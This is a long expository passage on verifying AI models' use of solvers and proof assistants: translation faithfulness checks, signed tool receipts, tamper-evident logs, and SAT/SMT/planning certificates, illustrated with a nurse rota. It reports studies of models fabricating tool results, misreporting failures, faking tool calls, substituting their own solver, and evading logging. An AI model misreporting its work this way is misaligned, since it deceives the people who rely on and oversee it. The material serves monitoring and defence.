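When another model makes the comparison, its approval can be unreliable. Ospanov and colleagues tested an automated judge that translated statements back and compared them with the originals. A translator called Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem. The judge accepted a translation as correct for 97.5% of the miniF2F test problems, while human reviewers did so for 62.7%. For a translator from the Kimina project, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

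Yet when Herald had only one attempt, automated grading accepted 49.6% of its translations, while human reviewers accepted 55.3%. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that 128 attempts give a translator many chances to produce a statement that the judge wrongly accepts. A developer who lets a model retry until a judge approves selects for the judge's mistakes as well as for good translations.

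Asking a judge to look for particular faults produces the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 descriptions of six kinds of error and 92 problems, many with known faults. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was much better at detecting omissions than changes to the claim itself. The whole run cost $6.86, so this is an affordable way to choose statements for a person to review, if that person has time to check about three false alarms for every real one.

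### Comparing two translations by proof

Two models can also translate a request separately, and a solver can check whether the results agree. The check is exact when both versions are clauses over the same variables, because the solver looks for an assignment that satisfies one version and violates the other. Given the three-clause rota and the four-clause rota, it would return the assignment "both work". The model could then ask the manager about that case.

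Equivalence is a weaker test for theorems. If Lean can prove two statements, it can also prove that they are equivalent, because both are true, even if they mean different things. By this test, the theorem about maxima is equivalent to its trivial version with the phrases swapped.

Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation by provable equivalence, so their definition has this weakness. Their test is more indirect. A language model writes probes, statements that should follow from the original or be enough to prove it. A prover then has 30 seconds to prove the same link between each probe and the candidate translation. One candidate stated that a function continuous on an interval is uniformly continuous there, but omitted the condition that the interval is closed. A probe using 1/*x* between 0 and 1 exposed the error.

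The time limit makes the weakness less serious, since a prover will seldom prove a hard theorem from scratch in 30 seconds, but it also causes the prover to miss about 7% of the connections that exist. The method needs to test both what the candidate translation implies and what implies it. A translation that claims too much still implies everything the original does, so it would pass the first test, while one that claims too little still follows from everything that implies the original, so it would pass the second. Testing only what the candidate implied lowered the method's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, from 0.91 to 0.80.

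The probes caught only 66% of errors in number types and similar declarations. They also missed an error in which the translator had stated a theorem about groups for monoids, a broader class of structures, because every probe gave the same result for both. On 384 statements from a real translator, the method agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model acting as judge scored 0.58.

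Comparing translations can't reveal a mistake they share. If both models misread "Ann or Ben" as "exactly one of them", their formal statements will match.

### Searching for counterexamples and contradictions

The most conclusive evidence that a statement is wrong is a counterexample or a proof that its assumptions contradict one another. The checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 79 counterexamples across the 13 versions, each a set of values that anyone can substitute into the theorem. The checkers' ordinary warnings are less conclusive. On ProverBench, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of these warnings without dismissing any confirmed fault.

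This kind of search misses any statement that is true and satisfiable but differs from the request, such as an inequality with its second half left out. The audit does not estimate how many faults the checkers missed. Mohammad and Sheikh reported that a related method, which flags any statement a prover fails to prove, missed 41.2% of faults.

Contradictions are also harder to interpret outside mathematics. Contradictory assumptions in a theorem almost always indicate an error, because nobody sets out to prove a theorem about objects that cannot exist. But a manager can easily ask for an impossible rota, and "unsat" is then the right answer. The solver also can't identify which of the four rota clauses the manager didn't ask for, because removing any one of them makes the problem solvable again. In a problem with thousands of clauses, however, it can narrow the conflict to a small group,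 so that the manager has only a few rules to read.

### Checking a proof tree step by step

When a whole problem is translated at once, one bad clause can make the entire translation unusable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) has the language model first reason in English and set out its argument as a tree, listing the premises or earlier steps that each step relies on. A translator then turns each step into a small, separate logic problem, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. The system keeps only the steps that pass.

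Across three sets of logic puzzles, 93% of the steps passed. If the model had answered "uncertain", the prover tried to prove the proposed conclusion, or its negation, from the premises and the surviving steps. It changed 378 answers this way, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 wrong changes, 19 replaced a correct answer.

Contradictory translations caused 41 of the 52 errors, since a prover can derive anything from conflicting premises. A typical mistake was reading "either … or" as allowing both options when the puzzle meant only one. The rota has the reverse mistake. In each case the prover reasoned correctly from premises that misread "or", so checking the steps separately did not help.

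The share of steps that pass gives some indication of whether the model's own answer is right. On one set, the model was right 91.3% of the time when every step passed and 65.5% when only some did. On the hardest set, the figures were 65.3% and 57.1%. Even when every step passed, the answer there was wrong about a third of the time, mainly because the model tended to stop before it reached the conclusion. The method also doesn't change definite answers, so the prover would not have overruled the model if it had said that no rota exists.

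### Having a person read the statement

For short requests, the manager can read the rules that the solver received. In LeanSide, students saw an English version of each translated step next to their own. They caught 83% of the translations that experts judged unfaithful and agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful ones. They usually missed an unfaithful translation when the system had verified the step and marked it green, because they went straight to the steps with error messages. In 11 rounds of revision, students discovered their own mistakes by noticing that the system had corrected them. Showing them the Lean code helped much less, and 20 of the 23 students said it added no information they needed.

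Experts can read the formal statement, but they also have to know what problem it was meant to express. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a November 2025 discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) reported that an AI system called Aristotle had proved problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

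Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, answered a few hours later that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof did not address the harder version, which came from the original paper. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of the easier version, which made it a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the solution within hours.

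Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a faulty formal statement that went undetected until the AI found a trivial proof. Bloom's account suggests that the Lean matched what Erdős wrote in 1997 and that Erdős may have miswritten his own problem, though Bloom calls this speculation. If Bloom is right, comparing the Lean with the published English would not have caught the error, and a checker would have needed to know the earlier paper.

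*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes another case, in which an AI system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. One of the other three depended on the meaning of "density". The system had disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remained open.

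For Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, a person checked the problems before any model attempted a proof. Bloom chose which version of an ambiguous problem to use, generally the hardest, and read all 18 machine-translated statements. The proof-checking software then accepts only proofs of those exact statements. This prevents a model from changing the problem later, but the benchmark still depends on Bloom's reading of the statements, for which the paper gives no error rate.

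Fixing the statement in advance also removes the temptation to adjust it to fit a result. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a language model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. Within hours, others had checked the counterexample in two proof assistants against a formal version of the conjecture registered beforehand. Similarly, a manager with a recurring rota could approve the formal rules once and let the model change only the names and dates.

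## Recording the call and comparing it with the model's report

Even if the formal statement is faithful, the model can misreport the solver's reply. For example, the solver might find that Ann and Ben can both work, but the model might report to the manager that no rota exists. Someone with a record of the call could find the mistake by reading one line.

### What to record

The record should contain the exact input, copied as the solver receives it, because this can differ from what the model wrote. For example, Amonkar and colleagues hid names and times from a model, and other software filled in the real values when the program ran.

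Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, showed that changing one value in a tool call can make a task fail. After a model had written its first tool call, the test software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as another city or another patient, and ran the altered call. Of 516 tasks that models had completed correctly without the change, 286 failed with it. It was rare for a model to notice the unexpected result and repeat the call. Gurram logged both versions of the arguments, which made it possible to trace most of these failures to the substitution.

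The name and version of the solver should come from the software that runs it, not from the model. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent was told to use CaDiCaL but wrote its own rudimentary SAT solver. Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* gives the exact package versions behind the published results, such as 4.14.1.0 for Z3.

The settings include time and memory limits and the random seed, which many solvers use to choose between equally good options. A different seed can change which rota the solver returns or whether it finishes in time, but not whether a rota exists. The time limit needs to be labelled as processor time or clock time, because software differs in which it counts.

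The record should also include the raw output, with any certificate, and the exit status, which is the number a program returns when it stops. SAT solvers such as CaDiCaL conventionally return 10 if they found a solution, 20 if they established that none exists, and 0 if they stopped without an answer. Finally, the record should show where the model used the result.

Incomplete records limit what anyone can check later. For 12,673 of the 33,583 runs that Gurram analysed, only the final answer and the number of steps had survived. Checking the answer alone is more lenient than checking the whole record. Of the 1,040 runs that Gurram could score both ways, 49% passed the answer check and 42% passed the full check.

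### How a timeout becomes "no solution exists"

Z3 can return "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". "Unknown" means it stopped without an answer, perhaps because it reached its own time limit or the problem contained arithmetic it cannot always decide.

In Szeider's system, the model's instructions for Z3 included a template with only two branches. If the result was "sat", the script exported the solution. Otherwise it printed "No solution exists that satisfies all constraints" and set the field "satisfiable" to false. A result of "unknown" would take the second branch. The model would then tell the manager that no solution exists, and its report would match the text it had received.

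Other templates in the same instructions had similar gaps. One searched for a counterexample to a property and printed "Property verified successfully." for any result other than "sat". Another tested whether two formulas were equal and treated any result other than "unsat" as a disproof. The first script would therefore report a property as verified when the solver returned "unknown", while the second would treat that result as a disproof. The instructions for SAT problems, as reproduced on Glama, a directory of such tools, required the script to export at least a true-or-false field, with no third value.

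This error can occur if Z3 gives up before the system's outer time limit and the script continues. If the outer limit expires first, the software stops the script and returns the status "timeout". The second language model that reviews results in Szeider's system might not catch the error, because it does not see the full history and the constraints may well match the request.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes these outcomes. It gives SMT solvers 30 seconds to look for a counterexample to each mathematical condition, and only "unsat" counts as verification. After a timeout, the condition remains unresolved, and the system passes it unchanged to an agent that tries to prove it in Lean.

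Clear labels matter because models report failures much more honestly when the tool's output labels them as failures. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 questions that a model could answer only by calling a tool, then made every call fail. Their main results cover 688 of these questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the tool returned an error status, including after a timeout, the model never misreported the failure. When the status was "ok" but the word "REDACTED" replaced the value, 45% of the model's responses either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it.

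The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%. It fell to 0.9% when the researchers required the model to state, in a line before its answer, whether it had retrieved a usable value. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

An "unknown" that a script has converted to "false" is harder to catch than a redacted value, since "false" is a plausible answer. An extra line from the model would not help, because the model gets no sign that anything failed. The software around the solver has to keep "unknown" distinct from "false". Sethi and colleagues suggest a similar repair for tools in general, which is to label failures before they reach the model.

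### A receipt for the rota call

A record is weak evidence if the model can write or edit it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes signed receipts instead. The model only requests a tool call, and the software around it, called the runtime, carries the call out. The runtime then computes a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash under the standard Basu uses. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key:

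signature = HMAC(key; receipt number, tool, input hash, output hash, time).

HMAC is a standard way to combine data with a key so that nobody without the key can produce the right result. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt number, but not the key.

HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable when a company checks its own system, but outside auditors need a signature they can check with a public key. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) gives the private signing key to a separate verification service. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) keeps the key in a program that sits between the model's software and its tools, and removes it from the settings passed to each tool.

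An invented receipt for the rota might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Receipt number | 0417 |
| Program | CaDiCaL 2.1.3; hash of the program file `7be1…` |
| Input | `p cnf 2 3`, `1 2 0`, `1 -2 0`, `-1 2 0`; hash `c93a…` |
| Settings | Seed 0; limits of 30 seconds of processor time and 2 GB of memory |
| Raw output | `s SATISFIABLE`, `v 1 2 0`; hash `05fd…` |
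| Exit status | 10 |
| Start and duration | 14:02:07; 0.01 seconds |
| Signature | `e8d4…`, covering all the fields above |

The first line of the input declares two variables and three clauses. The number 1 stands for "Ann works" and 2 for "Ben works", a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends each clause. In the output, both variables are true.

Suppose the model tells the manager that no rota exists and cites receipt 0417. In Basu's design, the model also labels each claim by its source, for example as direct tool output, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. A checking program looks up the receipt, confirms the signature and compares the claim with the recorded result. The recorded exit status is 10, so the claim is false. If the model had cited a nonexistent receipt, the lookup would have failed.

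Like other checks that start from the formal statement, this one would not catch a mistaken fourth clause.

Basu's own receipts would need two changes to suit a solver. They record the number of results and some extracted facts but have no field for the exit status, and a claim that nothing was found passes the check if the number of results is zero. A solver that runs out of time also returns zero solutions, so the claim "no rota exists" would pass after a timeout unless the runtime stored the exit status among the facts.

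The other change concerns the signature. Basu writes that altering the number of results would invalidate it, but the published formula covers neither that number nor the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could alter both without invalidating the signature. A checker could still detect this by recomputing both from the raw output, if someone had kept it.

### How many false reports receipts catch

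Basu tested the method on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each scenario contained a request, simulated tool outputs and a response. Basu left 600 responses correct and inserted errors into the other 1,200, with 200 of each type.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
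| A wrong value | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the model never fetched | 78.4% |

The method raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types in the table were equally common and their rates average 87%. The false report about the rota belongs in the second row of the table.

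Inserted errors are probably easier to catch than the ones models make themselves. To create a wrong count, Basu changed "3 emails" to "5 emails", which contradicts a number in the receipt. A model might instead write that the rules "leave little room" for a rota, and no field in the receipt would settle whether that was fair. The scenarios also can't show how often models make each kind of error, or whether a model trained against the check would learn to phrase its claims to pass. Basu acknowledges that a dishonest model could label its inferences as tool output. Even cooperative models left out the labels in 8% to 15% of responses.

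Maxwell's software looks for claims that the model has completed an action, such as saving a file, and compares them with signed receipts. On a fixed set of 250 examples, it raised false alarms on 10% of the acceptable responses. On 60 new runs with real tool calls, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable responses (38%). Six of these false alarms involved unfamiliar tool names. The other seven involved statements that the model had tried something and failed, which an honest report of a timeout might include.

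That software would probably not check the claim that no rota exists, because it requires a receipt only when the model says it has completed an action outside the conversation. A deployer that relies on a solver would need a rule that covers reports of the solver's verdicts as well as actions.

### Logs that reveal deletions and swaps

A signature shows whether someone has altered a receipt, but not whether someone has deleted one. A hash-chained log addresses this by including the hash of each entry in the next. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, then

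*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Removing or changing an old entry changes every later hash. But someone who holds the signing key could rebuild the whole chain or cut off its end, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest hash.

Maxwell also arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. The operator can then show that a receipt is in a log of 1,024 entries by supplying only ten other hashes. In Maxwell's tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts. The software records only the calls that pass through it, so a model that can also run commands directly could use a solver without leaving a receipt.

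A genuine receipt can still be attached to the wrong claim. If a model solves one rota for Monday and another for Tuesday, the software could present Monday's receipt as evidence about Tuesday. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording the exact position of each claim in the model's answer, then computing a single hash that covers the claim, its evidence and the run that produced it.

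The researchers tried 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim or a piece of evidence from one run to another, and their checker caught 1,275. Keeping citations and an execution log separately caught only 18% of the claims moved from another run, and giving both the same run number raised this to 23%. These results assume that the recording software produces an accurate record.

A valid record of this kind does not show that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues test that separately. A rule that counted shared words accepted 32% of unsupported claims, and a stricter rule that looked for conflicts accepted 7%. This check can be much simpler for a solver, because a program can compare the claim "no rota exists" with the solver's exit status.

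### Running the call again

A checker can also repeat the computation, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from rechecking a stored record. Rechecking the record took about 1.3 milliseconds for each run, while running the agent again took 16.9 seconds.

Replay works best when a tool always gives the same output for the same input. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls to simulated tools and reproduced every result, except for dates that depended on the day of the run. The test excluded the calendar tool because several sessions shared its data, so the same request could return different results.

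Solver runs can be repeated too, but only if the record includes the version, the seed and the number of processor threads. A time limit in seconds can change the result, because a slower computer may reach it before finding the answer. Z3 also accepts a limit on how much work it does, which makes a rerun easier to compare with the original. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the input or the solver.

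### Zero-knowledge proofs of execution

A zero-knowledge proof of execution can convince a checker that a particular program turned a particular input into a particular output, without the checker rerunning the program or seeing the private data it used. Researchers have built such systems for language models, including zkLLM and zkAgent. Unlike Basu's receipts, these proofs would let a customer confirm that a company had used the model it promised rather than a cheaper one.

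These proofs take a lot of computation. According to Basu, zkAgent takes minutes per query, and zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Both generally need specialised graphics processors. Basu is arguing for a competing method, but the gap between minutes and 15 milliseconds is large enough to rule out these proofs for most conversations.

They also leave open the same question as the less demanding methods. A language model can produce a false statement even when its computation runs without error, and a solver can run correctly on the wrong clauses. If the solver had a bug, the proof would still be valid for the faulty computation. A receipt establishes even less, because it shows only what the tool returned. Maxwell notes that a malicious tool could return a false success and still get a valid receipt.

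### Results that no tool returned

Models sometimes report a tool's result when no tool has run. Gurram measured this in 13 models, most of them well behind today's best, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. A run counted as fabricated if no tool had returned anything and the model still asserted a result that could only have come from a tool. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are lower bounds, since the rule missed about a third of the cases identified by a language model judge.

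The test software caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with a standard interface for tool calls. The rates of missing tool calls therefore depend on both the model and the software, and a developer could lower them by rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted request.

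Readers who see only the answer can easily miss this kind of fabrication. Gemini 2.0 Flash was correct on 63.4% of 306 tasks by a simple text-matching score, but on 5.6% by a check against the logged calls. Human annotators made similar mistakes. Three of them labelled 100 answers by comparing them with short task descriptions, and in eight cases at least two accepted a plausible answer even though the model had not run a tool.

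Gurram also tested a monitor that reads the record while the model works. It withholds the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool outputs. It takes about seven microseconds per run. But it could not detect fabrication when the model had made no call, because there was no tool output to compare with the answer. Checking for a receipt first would show that none existed, but the monitor would still have to identify that the answer claimed to report a tool's result.

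In other cases, the monitor was less useful than it first appeared. With GPT-4o mini, it reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 56% to 33% by withholding a third of all answers, but withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37%. Gurram claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the monitor reduced false answers for every model that called tools, but later withdrew the claim.

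Developers have found related behaviour in their own models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in ChatGPT were deceptive, down from 4.8% for the earlier o3. These figures include false accounts of the model's thinking as well as its actions, so they are not rates of fabricated tool results. The tool calls that OpenAI models faked while attacking Hugging Face are a more serious example.

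### What standards and law require

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its conventions for AI agents include a record for each tool call, with fields for the tool's name, an identifier and the type of any error. The arguments and the result are optional, partly because they may contain private data. If a developer leaves them out, the record might show that a solver ran, but not which clauses it received or what answer it returned. The seed and the resource limits would need extra fields.

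The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, lets a tool mark its reply as an error and advises developers to log tool use, but it does not require signed receipts. The error mark is also not enough to establish what happened inside a solver. Maxwell's software distinguishes normal completion, a tool error, a call rejected before it ran and a crash. But if a solver returned the word "timeout" in an ordinary reply, the software would record a normal completion.

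A draft internet standard called AER-1 would give receipts a common format, and Maxwell's software handled all 58 of the standard's official test receipts correctly. Protection against tampering is still unusual. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists the fields to record only for certain biometric systems, so it does not specifically require a solver's input, version or exit status. A rota system could count as high-risk if it assigned work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, but one that only applied the manager's three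 rules probably would not.

Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment.

### The missing reasons

If a hospital kept every field described above for its forty-nurse rota, an auditor could confirm that CaDiCaL received a particular set of clauses, ran for nine minutes and returned "unsat", and that the model reported this accurately. The auditor would still not know why no rota works. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an output that influenced a decision and evidence that supports it. The record shows that the "unsat" verdict led the model to report that no workable rota exists, but it contains no argument for the verdict.

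A full log of the search would be too long for the auditor to read, and a log of a neural solver's latent states would be no clearer. The ordinary record is short enough to read because it contains only the input clauses and the result "unsat" and omits how the solver reached that result.

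## Certificates from SAT, SMT and planning solvers

A short program can check a proposed rota by substituting its values into every clause. If the solver answers "unsat", meaning that no valid rota exists, there are no values to substitute. Similarly, adding up what a rota costs doesn't show that it is the cheapest possible, because a cheaper one might exist.

*Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) describes a similar imbalance in model checkers, which are programs that test whether a system can ever violate a required property. If a model checker finds a violation, it usually outputs the sequence of events that leads to it, which another program can replay. If it finds none, the user gets only the verdict. The paper proposed generating a proof when no violation is found.

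### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) sets out the general idea. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user has to trust that *y* is right. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate *w*. A separate checker takes *x*, *y* and *w*, and accepts *y* only if *w* proves that it is the right output for *x*.

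One of their examples, about graphs, also applies to staffing. Suppose a manager asks a program to split the staff into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they have quarrelled with. If a split exists, the split is the certificate. If none exists, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible when its length is odd. The manager can follow this argument without knowing how the program found the ring, or why every impossible case contains one.

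Such a checker does not depend on how the program reached its answer, so it catches mistakes in the algorithm as well as in the code. It also lets developers test a program on every input it receives, not only those with known answers. If the checker rejects a certificate, the answer may still be right, but the user has no grounds to rely on it. Two of the paper's authors adopted the approach after finding a bug in their own widely used software. By 2010 the group knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms.

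### Refuting the four rota clauses

A SAT solver's certificate for "unsat" is a list of new clauses, each justified by earlier ones. The list ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The mistranslated rota gives the solver these clauses, where *x* means "Ann works" and *y* means "Ben works":

| Number | Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* or *y* | Ann or Ben works |
| 2 | *x* or not *y* | Ben works only if Ann does |
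| 3 | not *x* or *y* | Ann works only if Ben does |
| 4 | not *x* or not *y* | Ann and Ben do not both work |

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, refutes the same four clauses in two steps. In LRAT, the most convenient format for checkers, they look like this:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line gives the new clause's number, its contents, a zero, the numbers of the clauses that justify it (the hints), and another zero. Step 5 adds the clause *x*, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The checker sets *x* to false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so *x* must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes *x* true and clause 3 then makes *y* true, which makes clause 4 false.

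The solver may have made millions of decisions to find the refutation, but the checker doesn't have to search, because the hints list the clauses it needs in the right order. For each hint except the last, the checker confirms that only one part of the clause can still be true and sets that part to true. At the last hint, every part of the clause must be false. If any of these checks fails, the checker rejects the step.

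*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) says that the first SAT certificates spelled out every inference, which slowed solvers down. Later formats, including the widely used DRAT, listed only the new clauses, so the checker had to work out why each one followed. In 2017, LRAT added hints to help the checker do this.

DRAT and LRAT also let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, for example to avoid exploring mirror images of the same rota. The checker confirms that each such addition cannot make a satisfiable set of clauses unsatisfiable, so a valid certificate can reach the empty clause only if the original clauses have no solution.

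The two-line certificate for the rota is valid, but the manager can still staff the ward, because the language model got clause 4 wrong. A certificate checker will not catch this mistake. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, calls this kind of result "a true theorem about the wrong formula". One remedy is to write the program that produces the clauses in a proof assistant and prove there that whenever the clauses have no solution, neither does the original problem. A hospital could do this for a program that turns a structured list of staffing rules into clauses, but not for a language model's reading of an email.

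The certificate does make the mistake easier to find. A program can follow the hints back from the empty clause and list the input clauses the refutation used, which here are all four.

### What SMT certificates add

Because SMT solvers also reason about numbers and other data, their certificates need further kinds of step. Suppose three nurses can work at most 12 hours each and a ward needs 40 hours between them:

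*h*₁ ≤ 12, *h*₂ ≤ 12, *h*₃ ≤ 12, *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ ≥ 40.

The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all four. The checker multiplies each inequality, adds the results and gets 40 ≤ 36, which is false. Finding the multipliers can take a solver some effort, but checking them takes only arithmetic. Philipp's certificates use this method for linear arithmetic and have other steps for equality, rounding and general rules. Even a tiny problem needs several steps. The certificate takes eight lines to derive a contradiction from "*a* equals *b*", "*p* holds for *a*" and "*p* does not hold for *b*".

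SMT solvers also rewrite a problem before they begin searching. They simplify expressions, introduce new symbols, and replace a general rule, such as "every nurse rests after a night shift", with particular cases. A bug at this stage changes the problem being solved, so the certificate has to justify each rewrite, starting from the original input. This requirement has limited SMT certificates, and Philipp notes that existing checkers either skip some steps or cover only part of what a solver does.

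Philipp's extended version of Z3 marks any step it cannot justify as a hole, and a hole always fails its check. The checker then works backwards from the contradiction to find the steps the refutation depends on. If any of those steps is a hole, the answer does not count as certified, but holes elsewhere do not affect certification.

### Counting and optimisation

Staffing rules often involve counts, which are awkward to write as clauses. A pseudo-Boolean constraint gives each true-or-false variable a weight and sets a minimum for the total, as in 3*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ ≥ 4. VeriPB is a certificate format for such constraints. A solver can derive new constraints through cutting-planes reasoning, which consists of adding existing constraints, multiplying them, dividing them and rounding up, or reducing weights that are larger than necessary.

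Cutting-planes proofs can be far shorter than proofs that reason with clauses. Suppose eleven nurses each need their own locker and there are only ten lockers. Adding up the nurses' requirements gives at least eleven occupied lockers, but adding up the lockers' limits gives at most ten, so the assignment is impossible. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) cites a classical result that proofs of this impossibility by resolution, the basic rule for combining clauses, grow exponentially with the number of lockers.

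The same format can show that a solution is the best possible. If a solver has found a rota that costs 7, it adds the constraint that the cost is at most 6 and derives a contradiction. The rota shows that 7 is achievable, and the contradiction rules out anything cheaper.

Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, give an example of one step in such a proof. In staffing terms, let *x*₁ to *x*₄ stand for four extra shifts that cost 3, 5, 5 and 6, and let *y*₁ and *y*₂ mean that Ann and Ben get leave. The solver has worked out that Ann's leave requires one of the first two extra shifts and Ben's requires one of the last two:

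*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ *y*₁ and *x*₃ + *x*₄ ≥ *y*₂.

Multiplying the first constraint by 3 and the second by 5, then adding them, gives

3*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 5*x*₃ + 5*x*₄ ≥ 3*y*₁ + 5*y*₂.

The left side cannot exceed the total cost, which must be at most 6, so 3*y*₁ + 5*y*₂ ≤ 6. Giving both nurses leave would make the sum 8, so the solver can skip every rota in which both are away. The certificate records this reasoning. A full proof of optimality combines many such steps.

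### Plans, and proofs that no plan exists

A plan is its own certificate. Validators such as VAL routinely check a plan by simulating its actions in order, confirming that each is possible at that point and that the last one reaches the goal.

Proving that no plan exists, or none below a certain cost, requires an argument about every possible sequence of actions. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, base theirs on an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever the planner does. Suppose a porter starts at ward 0, each move to a neighbouring ward costs 1, and the goal is ward 5. A suitable invariant is "the cost so far is at least the porter's ward number". The checker has to confirm three things:

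- It is true at the start, where both numbers are 0.
- No move can make it false, because a move adds 1 to the cost and at most 1 to the ward number.
- It is false for anyone who reaches ward 5 at a cost below 5.

Therefore, no plan can cost less than 5. Dold and colleagues write the invariant as pseudo-Boolean constraints, so an existing VeriPB checker can confirm all three parts. They prove that producing such certificates slows A\*, a standard search algorithm, by only a constant factor, provided that justifying its estimates of the remaining cost adds equally little overhead. That factor could still be large in practice. One common estimation method, which looks up costs in a precomputed table, meets the condition. For a second method, some steps of the proof take longer as the number of variables grows.

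The invariant for the porter is one short sentence because the reachable situations follow a simple pattern, but many problems have no such pattern. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, for most planning languages of interest, a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the size of the problem unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. Careful designs still keep certificates short for large classes of problems.

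Wang and Abdulaziz study planning in which actions take time and can overlap. Existing planners for such problems would need major changes to produce short certificates. Instead, they translate the problem into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks, and give the network to a model checker that already produces certificates. The translation is complicated enough that it could contain bugs, so they prove it correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

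### What certificates cost

Certificates can be too large to share. Heule, Kullmann and Marek's proof about colouring whole numbers takes up 200 terabytes, so they offered a 68-gigabyte archive from which others could reconstruct it. In August 2026, Szeider found that the link no longer worked.

Storage is now less of an obstacle, because Szeider's software checks an LRAT certificate while the solver is still writing it and then discards each part. It processed 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem without saving any of them. Memory use depends on how many clauses are active at once, and checking a certificate of about 500 gigabytes took less than 4 gigabytes of memory. But nobody can recheck a discarded certificate, so a sceptic has to rerun the solver.

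Time is a bigger concern for optimisation. Vandesande and colleagues added VeriPB certificates to MaxCDCL, a leading solver for MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT. Writing the certificates added 19% to the median solving time, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. Only six of 701 problems could no longer be solved within an hour.

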